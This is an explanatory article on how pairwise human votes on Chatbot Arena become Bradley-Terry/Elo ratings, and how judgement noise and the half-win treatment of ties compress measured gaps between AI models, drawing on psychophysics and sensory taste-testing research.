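# How ties and the limits of human judges shrink measured gaps between AI models

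## How pairwise votes become ratings

In pairwise human evaluation, a person sends a request to two AI systems and votes for the answer they prefer. A statistical model then turns many such votes into one score per system. The method suits open-ended requests, whose answers are hard for a program to grade, and it produces some of the most widely cited rankings in AI.

The best-known of these rankings began in spring 2023, when a research group called LMSYS opened a website where anyone could chat with two unnamed models and vote. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes. The top model was rated 87 points above the second and 311 points above the last. The site and the company that runs it are now both called Arena. On November 22, 2026, the site's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

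Scores at the top have meanwhile moved closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, tracked each company's best model on Arena. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, 1,322 to 1,117. The previous year's edition reported a spread of roughly 97 points among the top four models. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 25 points of each other. On Arena's scale, a 25-point lead gives the higher-rated model an expected score of about 53.6%, compared with 50% for equally rated models.

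The top models were still close together in Arena's November figures, although the leaders had changed. Google's best model had 1,527 points, Meta's 1,512 and Anthropic's 1,507. The top fifteen models spanned 34 points, and none of them came from OpenAI or xAI. Progress within a single company can be just as hard to see. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the leaderboard in September according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), had 1,502 points, while the company's Claude Opus 4.6, on the board since February, had 1,503.

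Stanford HAI interprets the March figures as showing that the leading models have become about equally good, so cost and reliability may matter more when people choose among them. That may be right, at least for the requests that Arena's users send. On many everyday requests, a stronger model has little room to do better. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for the 5.5% of prompts that demanded the most expertise, and reported "sharper separations between models" there.

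A small rating gap may mean that two models are close in quality, but it could also arise if voters fail to notice differences that matter. A voter who cannot check a proof may find a correct one and a subtly flawed one equally good. The scoring of ties could also shrink the gap, since about a third of Arena votes have named no winner, and counting each of these as half a win for both sides pulls the expected score towards 50%. All three explanations could be true at once, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not settle the matter. More votes would make the estimate of a 20-point gap more certain, but they would not widen the gap or help voters notice differences they had missed.

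### A battle and its four votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The user types any request, and two models picked by the site answer side by side, labelled only A and B. The user can continue the conversation until one model seems better, and then votes for A or B. Users who remain unsure can choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that votes cast after the reveal do not count. The designers asked for comparisons rather than absolute grades because a large and varied crowd would be unlikely to agree on a grading standard.

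A vote for model A or model B is decisive. A vote for neither is a tie, and a both-are-bad vote is usually counted as one too. Suppose 100 people compare the two models, and 42 choose A, 28 choose B and 30 choose neither. The tie share, T, is 30%. A's decisive win share, p, is 42 of the 70 decisive votes, or 60%.

Some votes now come with fewer options. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles partway through. It discards battles in which the user skips the vote, so in every vote it keeps from these chats, the user picked a winner.

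### From win share to rating points

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state it in terms of strengths. Every competitor has a positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Taking logarithms turns strengths into scores, and the odds of a win then depend only on the difference between two scores. In Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, with D for A's rating minus B's, the model reads:

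P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. Solving for D gives the conversion from win share to points:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For the two models above, p = 0.6 gives odds of 1.5, and D comes to about 70 points if only the decisive votes enter the calculation. The same formula, applied to the gaps on Arena, gives these expected scores:

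| Rating gap | Where it occurred | Expected score of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | First and second place, November 2026 | 51.0% |
| 22 | Best models of four companies, March 2026 | 53.2% |
| 97 | Top four models, a year earlier | 63.6% |
| 205 | OpenAI and Google, early 2023 | 76.5% |

With hundreds of models, most pairs meet rarely or never. The fitting procedure finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, and it estimates the gap between two models that never met by adding their rating gaps to models they both faced. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds that A beats C are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce who beats whom.

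Arena at first updated its ratings after every battle, as chess federations do. It later switched to fitting the whole history of votes at once, reasoning that most models, unlike chess players, do not get better or worse over time. Arena, then called LMArena, also extended the rating model to adjust for answer style. The March 2026 figures come from a style-controlled leaderboard, so strictly speaking the percentages in the table apply to answers of equal style.

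The formula covers only wins and losses, so the table gives an expected score, which counts a tie as half a win. Statisticians have also extended the formula to give ties their own probability.

Reward models, which are trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, use the same formula. Training adjusts the model's scores so that a larger gap between two answers means a higher probability that people chose the higher-scoring one. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, using the scores in place of human judgement.

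### Judges whose impressions vary

Bradley and Terry's formula gives the probability of a vote but doesn't explain why one person might prefer A today and B tomorrow. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had offered an explanation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He described an observer who compares samples of handwriting for excellence, or other specimens for weight or shade of grey. Each sample produces what he called a "discriminal process" in the observer, which could be mental, neural or chemical. If one sample seems better than another, the two processes differ on that occasion, but the same samples may leave different impressions on another.

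Impressions of a single item thus scatter around an average, and this scatter is what judgement noise means here. Thurstone took care, in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, to distinguish it from ordinary errors of observation. The scatter belongs to one item, whereas an error in a comparison pools the scatter of two. If the impressions are independent and follow normal curves, the probability of preferring B to A is

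P(B over A) = Φ((b − a) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where a and b are the average impressions, σ_A and σ_B measure their scatter, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide separation makes a preference for B more likely, and a wide scatter brings the probability back towards one half.

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of excellence, each with 1.5 times the scatter of the one before. B's average is one σ_A above A's, and C's is one σ_B above B's. The formula gives B a 71% chance of being preferred to A, and C the same chance of being preferred to B. Judges notice the two differences equally often, so someone who saw only the votes would report two equal steps, even though the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

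Arena's ratings rest on a similar assumption. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each item's score includes random noise drawn from a bell curve slightly more lopsided than Thurstone's. A rating gap is therefore a difference in quality divided by the amount of noise. Suppose judges prefer A 60% of the time, then become twice as noisy while the two models stay the same. A's share of the votes falls to 55%, and the rating gap falls from 70 points to 35.

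### Tie thresholds and discrimination limits

A voter with a tie button must also decide how much better one answer has to seem before naming it the winner. This margin is the tie threshold. In the simplest version, the voter forms an impression of each answer and presses "tie" whenever the two impressions differ by less than the threshold.

If the unit is the pooled noise of a comparison (the square root in Thurstone's formula), a true advantage of 0.19 for A and a threshold of 0.39 reproduce the earlier example's votes of 42% for A, 28% for B and 30% ties. If voters become more reluctant to pick a winner and the threshold rises to 1, ties rise to 67% of the votes, even though the models and the noise are unchanged. The tie share alone therefore cannot show how similar two models are, because it also depends on how readily voters pick a winner.

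The discrimination limit is the smallest difference between two items that judges can reliably detect in a single comparison, however willing they are to vote. Psychologists call this a just-noticeable difference and often set it at the point where judges pick the greater of two items three times out of four. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone objected to treating such differences as equal units by definition. He started from the separation between the two items and the variability of the impression each one makes. On this view, the limit is a chosen point on a smooth curve, and judges still pick the better item slightly more often than chance below it, as long as there is some difference.

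That slight excess can add up to a clear result over thousands of votes, so a difference too small for one voter to perceive reliably may still produce a trustworthy ranking. Having too few votes is a separate problem because it leaves the ratings uncertain. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of ranks that its confidence intervals allow, and calls two models tied when their ranges overlap. These ties reflect uncertainty about the ratings, not the number of people who pressed the tie button.

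A 25-point Elo gap is small next to the 191 points that correspond to three wins in four, but it can still include differences that voters notice, because the two models write new answers in every battle. The gap gives an expected score of 53.6%, which could mean that one model's answers are always slightly better. It could equally mean that they are plainly better on 7 requests in 100 and indistinguishable from the rival's on the other 93. Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a monthly roundup, is closer to the second description, saying that performance gaps "are more granular than they appear on aggregate leaderboards". The remark introduces a product that sends each prompt to the model best suited to it, so Arena has a commercial interest in the claim, though the separate ranking on expert prompts also supports it.

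### What a gap is measured in

Ratings have no natural zero, because adding the same number to all of them changes none of the predicted votes. *Polyrating* (2024) points out that a model's coding rating therefore cannot be compared directly with its rating on another task, since every rating fitted to coding requests could rise by 40 points and match the votes equally well. Arena multiplies its fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

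Percentages of ratings are misleading because Arena adds 1,000 to each rating. Stanford HAI reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. Without the added 1,000, the same 39 points would have been a lead of more than 8%.

Differences between ratings are more meaningful than individual ratings, since they predict votes. But they have no natural unit as a measure of quality, because their size depends on how noisy the judges are and how the calculation treats ties. A gap is therefore compressed only relative to another gap, such as the one between the same two models under a different rule for ties or with more careful judges. The top models changed during the year in which the gap fell from 97 points to 22, so that drop alone cannot show whether the scale shrank or the models became closer in quality.

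## Weights and taste panels as tests of what judges can tell apart

Nobody can look up which of two chatbot answers is better, so it is hard to check whether an Arena voter chose correctly. With weights, an experimenter knows which of two is heavier, can make the difference as small as they like, and can count how often a person gets it right. Psychologists have run such experiments since the nineteenth century, and food companies later ran their own with drinks, cookies and potato chips. Together they have studied how informative a choice is when the person making it feels no difference.

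### Peirce and Jastrow's scale

In the early 1880s, many psychologists believed that two sensations had to differ by some minimum, the *Unterschiedsschwelle* or difference threshold, before anyone could tell them apart. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow doubted that this threshold existed. Their paper *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in October 1884, traced errors of judgement to many small disturbances on the way from the skin to the brain. Such errors follow a bell curve, like an astronomer's errors of measurement, and they average out. People should then pick the stronger sensation more often than not, however slight the difference. If a threshold existed, they would be wrong as often as right about any difference below it.

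The two men tested each other with a converted post-office scale. A kilogram in the pan pressed a small rubber-capped plate against the observer's fingertip with a quarter of that weight. The operator added a small extra weight and took it off again, or started with it in place, took it off and put it back. The observer had to say which had happened. A shuffled pack of red and black cards decided the order each time, and a screen hid the operator's movements. Each man made 150 judgements in a two-hour sitting.

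Observers had to answer, but they also rated their confidence from 0 to 3. A 1 meant they leaned distinctly towards one answer, while a 0 meant they had no preference, to the point that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". An Arena voter who felt that way would probably press the tie button.

| Observer | Extra weight | Answers given at confidence 0 | Correct at confidence 0 | Correct at confidence 1 |
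|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 or 60 g | 706 of 1,125 (63%) | 62% | 82% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 or 60 g | 1,123 of 1,975 (57%) | 70% | 84% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 or 20 g | 1,560 of 1,675 (93%) | 67% | 86% |

In total they gave 3,389 answers without feeling any preference, and 2,257 (67%) were correct. Coin flips would have produced about 1,695 correct answers, and luck would rarely shift that number by more than 60.

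Confidence still helped predict accuracy, since answers at confidence 1 were right far more often. Peirce and Jastrow found that the average confidence mark rose roughly with the logarithm of the odds of being right, the quantity that the Bradley-Terry model converts into a rating gap. They concluded that the feeling of a difference has no threshold either and disappears only when the difference does, although observers often overlook it.

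A tie button would have changed these results a great deal. If Jastrow had pressed it every time he marked 0 with the lighter weights, there would have been 99 correct decisive votes, 16 wrong ones and 1,560 ties. Under the half-win rule, which scores a tie as half a win for each side, the correct answer would get an expected score of 52.5%, or 17 Elo points. Jastrow's actual forced answers were 68% correct, which is equivalent to 130 points. Counting only the decisive votes gives 86%, or 317 points. The half-win rule therefore shrinks the gap almost eightfold compared with forced choice, while leaving ties out more than doubles it. Few voters are as cautious as Jastrow was here, so the effect on a leaderboard should be much smaller.

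The experiment had only two observers, and both knew what they hoped to find. Jastrow also unconsciously kept count of how often each order had come up in a set and let the count guide his answers, which may have helped him a little. Peirce and Jastrow explained that a 0 ruled out only a leaning they could notice with reasonable attention. They planned to follow the error curve down to a quarter of the difference at which an observer is right three times in four. The bell curve predicts about 57% correct answers there, so the experiment could have missed a lower threshold. They claimed only that their results "destroy all presumption" in favour of a threshold.

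### Coin flips or a slight lean

A hard threshold is simple to write down. Let k be the probability that a judge notices the difference. Judges who notice it answer correctly, and the rest guess:

P(correct) = k + (1 − k)/2

On the threshold account, an unnoticed difference has no influence on the answer, so forced choices made at confidence 0 should split evenly, but Peirce's and Jastrow's did not. The threshold could still lie below the level at which people report a leaning, but then a report of no difference, such as a tie vote, would no longer show that the difference was below the threshold.

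Thurstone's account of varying impressions has no such cut-off, because the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression on that occasion. In its complete form, the law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two average impressions, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure the scatter around them. The term x₁₂ converts the share of judgements in favour of item 1 into a distance along the standard normal curve, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.67 when item 1 wins three times in four. The correlation between the two impressions is r, which is zero if they are independent. Thurstone described two ways they might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, which makes r positive. The mood then largely cancels out of the comparison, so a given difference produces a more lopsided vote. Contrast can make r negative,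 because an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse.

The full law has too many unknowns for small experiments. Even if r is the same for every pair, solving it takes at least five items, which give ten pairings from which to estimate nine quantities. Thurstone therefore offered simpler versions. In the simplest, every item has the same scatter and r is zero, so the separation equals x₁₂ times √2, in units of one item's scatter. He also extended the law from one observer judging many times to many people judging once each. He considered this safe as long as the judges do not split into camps with opposite tastes in particular features, which is a demanding condition for a crowd of chatbot users.

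Thurstone's law doesn't allow for ties, because he wrote it for experiments with two permitted answers. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* he told any reader who insisted on a middle category that "this paper is of no interest to him". The law also assumes that any difference in impression, however small, decides the choice, which he thought was probably not quite true for differences near zero. If judges guess whenever two impressions nearly match, they choose the better item less often. The effect is small when they guess only over a narrow range of differences, because within that range the better item makes the stronger impression only slightly more often than the worse one.

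The half-win rule has the same effect as making every tied voter flip a coin. That would be exactly right if people had hard thresholds and voted for a tie only when the difference fell below them. If judgement noise is continuous, tied voters who were made to choose would pick the better item more than half the time, as Jastrow did two times out of three, and the half-win rule discards that preference.

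Taste experiments are also evidence against hard thresholds. In one experiment, subjects received three samples of water, two distilled and one from the tap. *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992) found that they chose the tap water as their favourite significantly more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out. If there were a hard threshold, subjects who noticed no difference would choose a favourite at random, and those who noticed one might prefer either kind of water, so preference could never be more consistent than identification.

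Preference had the advantage because the two questions require different kinds of decision. To choose a favourite, a subject needs only the strongest of three impressions, while finding the odd sample means judging which two are most alike. By chance, two cups of the same water can seem more different from each other than from the third. Some researchers had concluded instead that liking is more sensitive than conscious comparison. But Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, repeated the experiment with extra conditions, including two in which the preference question had the same decision structure as the search for the odd sample, and in those two preference did no better.

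If the waters differ by one unit of judgement noise, someone looking for the strongest taste finds the tap water 63% of the time, while someone looking for the odd sample finds it 42%. Guessing would give 33% in both tasks. Geelhoed and colleagues could fit all their data by assuming that every subject perceived the same difference and that 25% of them preferred distilled water. With a one-unit difference, such a group would still choose tap water as its favourite in about half of the sets.

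Other tasks sometimes detect differences better than preference questions do. *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests* compared three tasks and found repeated paired comparisons the most sensitive and preference rankings the least. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* points out that asking which product people prefer, which one is a given brand, or whether two are the same can each bias the result. The smallest difference a judge can detect therefore depends on the question as well as the judge. An Arena voter who could not say how two answers differ may still have a usable preference between them.

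### A test with a "no preference" option

Food companies often want to let people say that they have no preference. The *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) from ASTM, an international standards body, covers both this format and one in which people must choose between two products.

Sensory scientists call the version with a third option the 2-AC protocol, short for two-alternative choice. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe it with two parameters. The difference between the average impressions of the two items is δ, and the tie threshold is τ. Both are in units of the scatter of a single item. A comparison involves two items, so its scatter is √2, and the probabilities are

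P(better item preferred) = Φ((δ − τ)/√2)

P(worse item preferred) = Φ((−δ − τ)/√2)

Everything else is a tie. As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some extensions of the Bradley-Terry model to ties use the same two quantities with a slightly different curve.

Suppose 34% of people prefer the better item, 30% prefer the worse one and 36% have no preference. On the standard normal curve, 34% corresponds to −0.412 and 30% to −0.524. Multiplying both by √2 gives

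δ − τ = −0.583

−δ − τ = −0.742

Adding the two equations gives τ ≈ 0.66, and subtracting them gives δ ≈ 0.08. The difference δ is only about an eighth of the tie threshold τ, but it can still be detected from the votes.

Votes can reveal a difference this far below the threshold because judgements are noisy. If impressions never varied, everyone would vote for a tie and the data would contain no trace of the difference. With noise, the difference between two impressions sometimes exceeds the threshold in one direction and sometimes in the other. Identical items would each get 32% of the votes, with 36% ties. A δ of 0.08 moves two percentage points from one item to the other and leaves the tie share at 36%. Nearly all of the information about small differences is therefore in the balance of the decisive votes. Measuring that balance takes many votes, because with only 100 the standard error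 of δ would be about 0.16, twice the estimate.

A difference of 0.08 is tiny by the standards of food testing. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) describes values between 0.5 and 1 as a slight difference that some assessors will miss. But 0.08 would matter on a leaderboard. People forced to choose would pick the better item 52.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 15 Elo points, nearly half the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November.

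The *R-companion to* the 2012 paper, by Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, provides code for these calculations and an invented example that shows why the tie share is a poor guide to the threshold. Of 100 women, 60 prefer one product, 20 prefer the other and 20 have no preference. Of 100 men, 70 prefer the first product, 10 prefer the second and 20 have no preference. The tie share is 20% in both groups, but fitting each group separately gives a τ of 0.42 for the women and 0.54 for the men. The men perceive a larger difference between the products, which by itself would lower their tie share, so they must also have a higher threshold for stating a preference.

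If the model is right, adding a tie option should change the votes but not the estimate of δ. *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) tested this with salt solutions of different strengths. The average estimated difference was 1.66 when subjects had to choose and 1.54 when they could answer "no difference", which correspond to 88% and 86% correct in forced choices. The estimates agree well, but these solutions differed by about twenty times as much as the items in the example above. The experiment therefore supports the method for differences that people can taste fairly easily. For much smaller differences, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

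### Preferences between identical samples

Most people who compare two samples of the same thing still name a favourite. In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed a large number of consumers pairs of cigarettes from the same production run. When asked for an overall preference, 40% chose one cigarette, 40% chose the other and 20% had no preference.

Such a placebo pair shows how people answer when there is no difference to detect. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), most consumers stated a preference between identical samples of potato chips, orange juice or chocolate chip cookies. These false preferences were somewhat rarer when people rated how much they liked each sample instead of choosing between the two. They were rarest on a six-point scale, simply because two ratings are more likely to match when there are fewer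 grades to choose from.

Better tasters do not seem to choose "no preference" more often. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015), from Compusense, a company that makes software for sensory tests, describes three test designs that mix identical pairs with different ones. Compusense (2018) tried the designs on 90 consumers, using samples with 7% and 8% sugar. In each design, fewer than 30% chose "no preference", both among people who could tell the samples apart and among those who could not.

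People can honestly prefer one of two identical samples, because two sips of the same juice can taste different. In the 2-AC model, the cigarette result follows from a δ of zero and a τ of 0.36. But people may also state a preference because the test seems to call for one. Someone who is given two cups and asked which is nicer will reasonably assume that the cups differ. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics.

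Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, showed how strong these cues can be. Under ordinary instructions, only about 20% to 35% of consumers passed the placebo test by reporting no preference. When the researchers reversed the expectation created by the instructions, 80% to 90% passed. In the 2-AC model, the tie threshold rose from between 0.36 and 0.64 to between 1.8 and 2.3, a roughly fourfold increase that doesn't require any change in the consumers' ability to taste.

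Researchers have several ways of correcting for false preferences:

- **Comparing with the placebo pair.** Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, test whether the answers to the real pair differ from the answers to an identical one. If 80% of people state a preference between identical cigarettes, then 80% doing so for two brands is no evidence that they noticed a difference.
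- **Removing people who fail.** The placebo pair can also identify consumers who avoid the "no preference" option, whom the researchers then leave out. Under ordinary instructions this is costly, since by Xia and colleagues' figures it discards at least 65% of the sample.
- **Fitting both pairs together.** Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, put both sets of answers into one model. The placebo pair, for which δ should be zero, helps to show how readily people state a preference, and the real pair can then give a better estimate of δ.

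Some companies use a fixed baseline instead of a new placebo test. They estimate once how many people state a preference between identical products of a certain type, and call the result an "identicality norm". Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that an earlier test based on such norms produced too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample. They compared five alternatives and recommended two that worked at ordinary sample sizes.

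A norm can also reveal disagreement that a simple vote count would hide. Suppose the norm for a product is 40% for each sample and 20% ties, and a new recipe then splits consumers 44% to 44% with 12% ties. Neither recipe wins, but ties are less common than with identical samples, which suggests that many consumers taste a difference and disagree about which recipe is better. If half of the consumers preferred each recipe, with equal strength, the 2-AC model would give a δ of about 1.4 for each group, large enough for many people to notice. Two AI models with equal ratings could likewise suit different users.

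Researchers can also look for guessers by having people taste the same pair twice. According to the market-research magazine Quirk's, removing people who contradict themselves on the second tasting typically eliminates about 80 of 250 respondents. Quirk's also reports that in a database of 119 tests, this uncovered 13 significant differences that simpler procedures had missed. But many guessers remain, because someone choosing at random repeats the same choice half the time. If all 80 were guessing, about 80 more guessers probably remained.

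Three-sample designs avoid some of these problems but create others. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test*, 256 consumers tasted orange juices that were easy to confuse. A single odd sample biased their answers in every three-sample design, and the researchers concluded that the three-sample preference test is not valid unless people repeat it.

### What the tie threshold measures

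Much of the evidence about τ concerns people's habits of answering, although its name suggests a limit of perception. Changing the instructions changed τ about fourfold. Jastrow's confidence marks varied in a similar way. When he moved from the heavier weights to the lighter ones, his accuracy for a given difference improved with practice, yet the share of judgments for which he marked his confidence as zero rose from 57% to 93%. The smaller differences explain part of the rise, but Peirce and Jastrow also attributed it to Jastrow no longer having the feel of the 60-gram difference fresh in his memory for comparison. A voter who has just seen one answer turn into nonsense may likewise find the next pair nearly equal.

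People can also call a tie when they notice a difference but don't care about it. Two of Compusense's designs allowed for this by first asking consumers whether they had a preference. Those who did then said which sample they preferred, and those who didn't had to try to tell the samples apart. Arena's tie button has no such follow-up, so the votes alone do not show whether a voter failed to notice a difference or didn't care about it.

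Thresholds also vary between people, which can shrink an estimate of δ even when the model handles ties correctly for any single voter. In an extreme case with a true δ of 0.5, half of the voters always name a winner (τ = 0) and the other half are very cautious (τ = 2). Overall, the better item would get 39% of the votes and the worse one 20%, with 41% ties. Fitting the 2-AC model to these totals gives a δ of 0.40, a fifth too low, because it assumes one threshold for everybody. Letting the threshold vary from person to person would avoid this, but that requires several votes from each person.

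The 2-AC model therefore corrects for the tie threshold only as well as it describes voters. The main advantage of forced choice is that it removes the threshold from the data. But it also hides when voters felt no difference, and because those voters must still choose, their answers may depend on which item came first or looked longer.

### When more votes cannot help

Many unsure votes can produce a reliable ordering only if the average perceived difference, δ, is not zero. If δ is zero, the two items win equally often whatever the tie threshold, and more votes only bring the result closer to an even split.

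Votes can fail to separate two items even when the items differ in ways that matter, as with a flawed proof whose error no voter can spot and which leaves no other trace in the answer. Such a flaw may fit the hard-threshold account better than weights do, because a reader either finds the error or doesn't. Even then, a few capable readers would be enough to reveal the difference. If 5% of voters find the error and the others guess, the correct proof wins 52.5% of forced choices. Votes are useless here only if nobody finds the error, and the remedy then is better judges or more help for the same ones.

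An average of zero can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out, as with the two recipes. More votes will not produce a winner in that case either, but placebo pairs or repeated votes can show that people perceive a difference.

Peirce and Jastrow also noted in passing that their argument about averaging holds only "apart from constant errors". If voters favour the answer on the left, or the longer answer whatever its content, that preference does not average out. A large number of votes will then produce a clear winner even when the judges perceive no difference in quality. Shuffling the order, as Peirce and Jastrow did with their cards, removes the effect of position but not of length, because an answer's length is the same wherever it appears.

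When δ is zero, votes can at least show that any perceived difference is small. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* describes an equivalence test for this, in which the researcher chooses a limit in advance and tests whether the difference is below it. With a tie threshold of 0.66, an even result from 10,000 votes would rule out a δ above about 0.03, or roughly 6 Elo points.

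## Counting a tie as half a win on Chatbot Arena

Arena has changed its rating method several times since 2023, but wherever it has documented how it treats ties, it counts a tie as half a win for each model, as in chess. Voters have picked no winner in about a third of Arena's votes, so this convention has a large effect on rating gaps.

### From running updates to a single fit

Arena's first leaderboard, in May 2023, used online Elo, which adjusts two ratings after every vote. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces the code from Arena's notebook. Every model starts with 1,000 points. For each vote, the code calculates model A's expected score, E, from the current ratings and then updates A's rating:

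new rating = old rating + K × (Y − E)

Y is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins, and ½ if the user votes for a tie or rejects both answers. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K controls the size of each change. Arena set it to 4, well below the 32 common in chess, to keep the ratings stable.

If model A has 1,100 points and model B has 1,000, A's expected score is 0.64. A gains 1.44 points for a win and loses 2.56 for a defeat. It loses 0.56 points for a tie, because half a win is less than its expected score. Over many votes, these gains and losses cancel out once A's expected score matches its average result, with each tie counted as half a win.

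Online Elo gives recent votes more influence, so the order of the votes matters. When the notebook processed one set of votes in reverse, GPT-4o replaced a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place. LMSYS had tried to stabilize the ratings by combining results from 1,000 random orderings, but the resulting confidence intervals were too wide. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, and announced that it was "counting a tie as half a win and half a loss".

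The fit works as follows. If P is the model's probability that A beats B, each vote contributes

Y × log P + (1 − Y) × log(1 − P)

to a total, and the software searches for the ratings that make this total as large as possible. A win for A contributes log P, a loss contributes log(1 − P), and a tie contributes half of each. Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations from 19 Minutes*, describes how LMSYS did this with standard software that accepts only wins and losses. It entered every vote twice. Both copies of a decisive vote were identical, while a tie became one win and one loss. Clayton's faster version starts every vote at ½, then changes votes for A to 1 and votes for B to 0. A both-are-bad vote stays at ½, since it names neither model.

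With only two models, the total is largest when P equals the average of Y. With many models, the fit makes each model's predicted score, added up over all its battles, equal the score it earned. Online Elo also adjusts ratings to bring predicted scores closer to earned scores, and both methods count a tie as half a win. LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking.

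The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so scoring a tie as ½ fits the model to votes it cannot produce. LMSYS allowed for this kind of mismatch in its 2024 paper. It let results take any value between 0 and 1, defined the ratings as those that best fit the results, and used "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the model's formula for wins is wrong.

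### The rule in 2026

Clayton's faster code, written when Arena had about 1.7 million votes, kept the half-win rule. Arena has since moved to a new package called Arena-Rank. LMArena announced upgrades with it, including new weights for battles and faster calculation of confidence intervals, but no new treatment of ties. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated on April 30, 2026, the company has logged all changes to its methodology since July 2025 in its changelog. The half-win rule was very probably still in force on October 26, 2026, though the evidence is only that Arena had recorded no change to the scoring of ties there by then.

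In July 2025, Arena began giving a battle less weight the more often its two models are paired, so a tie between rarely matched models can now count for more than one between models that meet often. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from one-model chats. These votes are never ties, so they lower the overall tie share.

Treating a both-are-bad vote as a tie is also a choice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but a both-are-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss. In the Bradley-Terry model, a loss for A is a win for B, so recording a both-are-bad vote as a loss for each model would contribute log(1 − P) + log P, exactly twice the contribution of a tie. The vote would then count twice as much as a tie as evidence that the answers were equally good, even though two losses may seem closer to what the voter meant. Ratings depend only on differences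 between models, so they cannot show that a voter found two answers equally poor.

### How much the rule shrinks a gap

With T again for the tie share and p for the decisive win share, the stronger model's expected score, S, is

S = (1 − T) × p + T/2

Rearranging gives

S = ½ + (1 − T) × (p − ½)

Among decisive votes, the stronger model's lead over an even split is p − ½. Counting each tie as half a win multiplies that lead by 1 − T. With 30% ties, for instance, 70% of the lead remains. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whatever makes people vote for a tie.

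Ratings are logarithms of odds, so one more step is necessary. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of expected score is worth about 7 Elo points. For small gaps, therefore,

rating gap with half-wins ≈ (1 − T) × rating gap from decisive votes

Vote shares for a worked example come from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, who studied Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. On average, 63.9% of votes were decisive, and the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes. If these were the figures for a single pair, the decisive votes alone would give

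400 × log₁₀(0.667 / 0.333) ≈ 121 points

With the half-win rule, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.639 × 0.167 = 0.607, and the gap is

400 × log₁₀(0.607 / 0.393) ≈ 75 points

The half-win gap is 62% of the decisive-vote gap, close to the 64% that the approximation predicts.

The example is only illustrative because the two shares come from slightly different sets of pairs. The 63.9% covers all 2,231 pairs, while the 66.7% covers the 1,840 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points. Both figures also average over lopsided and close pairs, so they may not describe any particular pair.

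The remaining votes in the study were 19.0% ties and 17.1% both-are-bad votes. Other ways of scoring them would give the same pair quite different gaps:

| Treatment of votes that name no winner | Expected score of the stronger model | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 66.7% | 121 |
| Count ties as half-wins, leave out both-are-bad votes | 62.9% | 92 |
| Count both kinds as half-wins | 60.7% | 75 |
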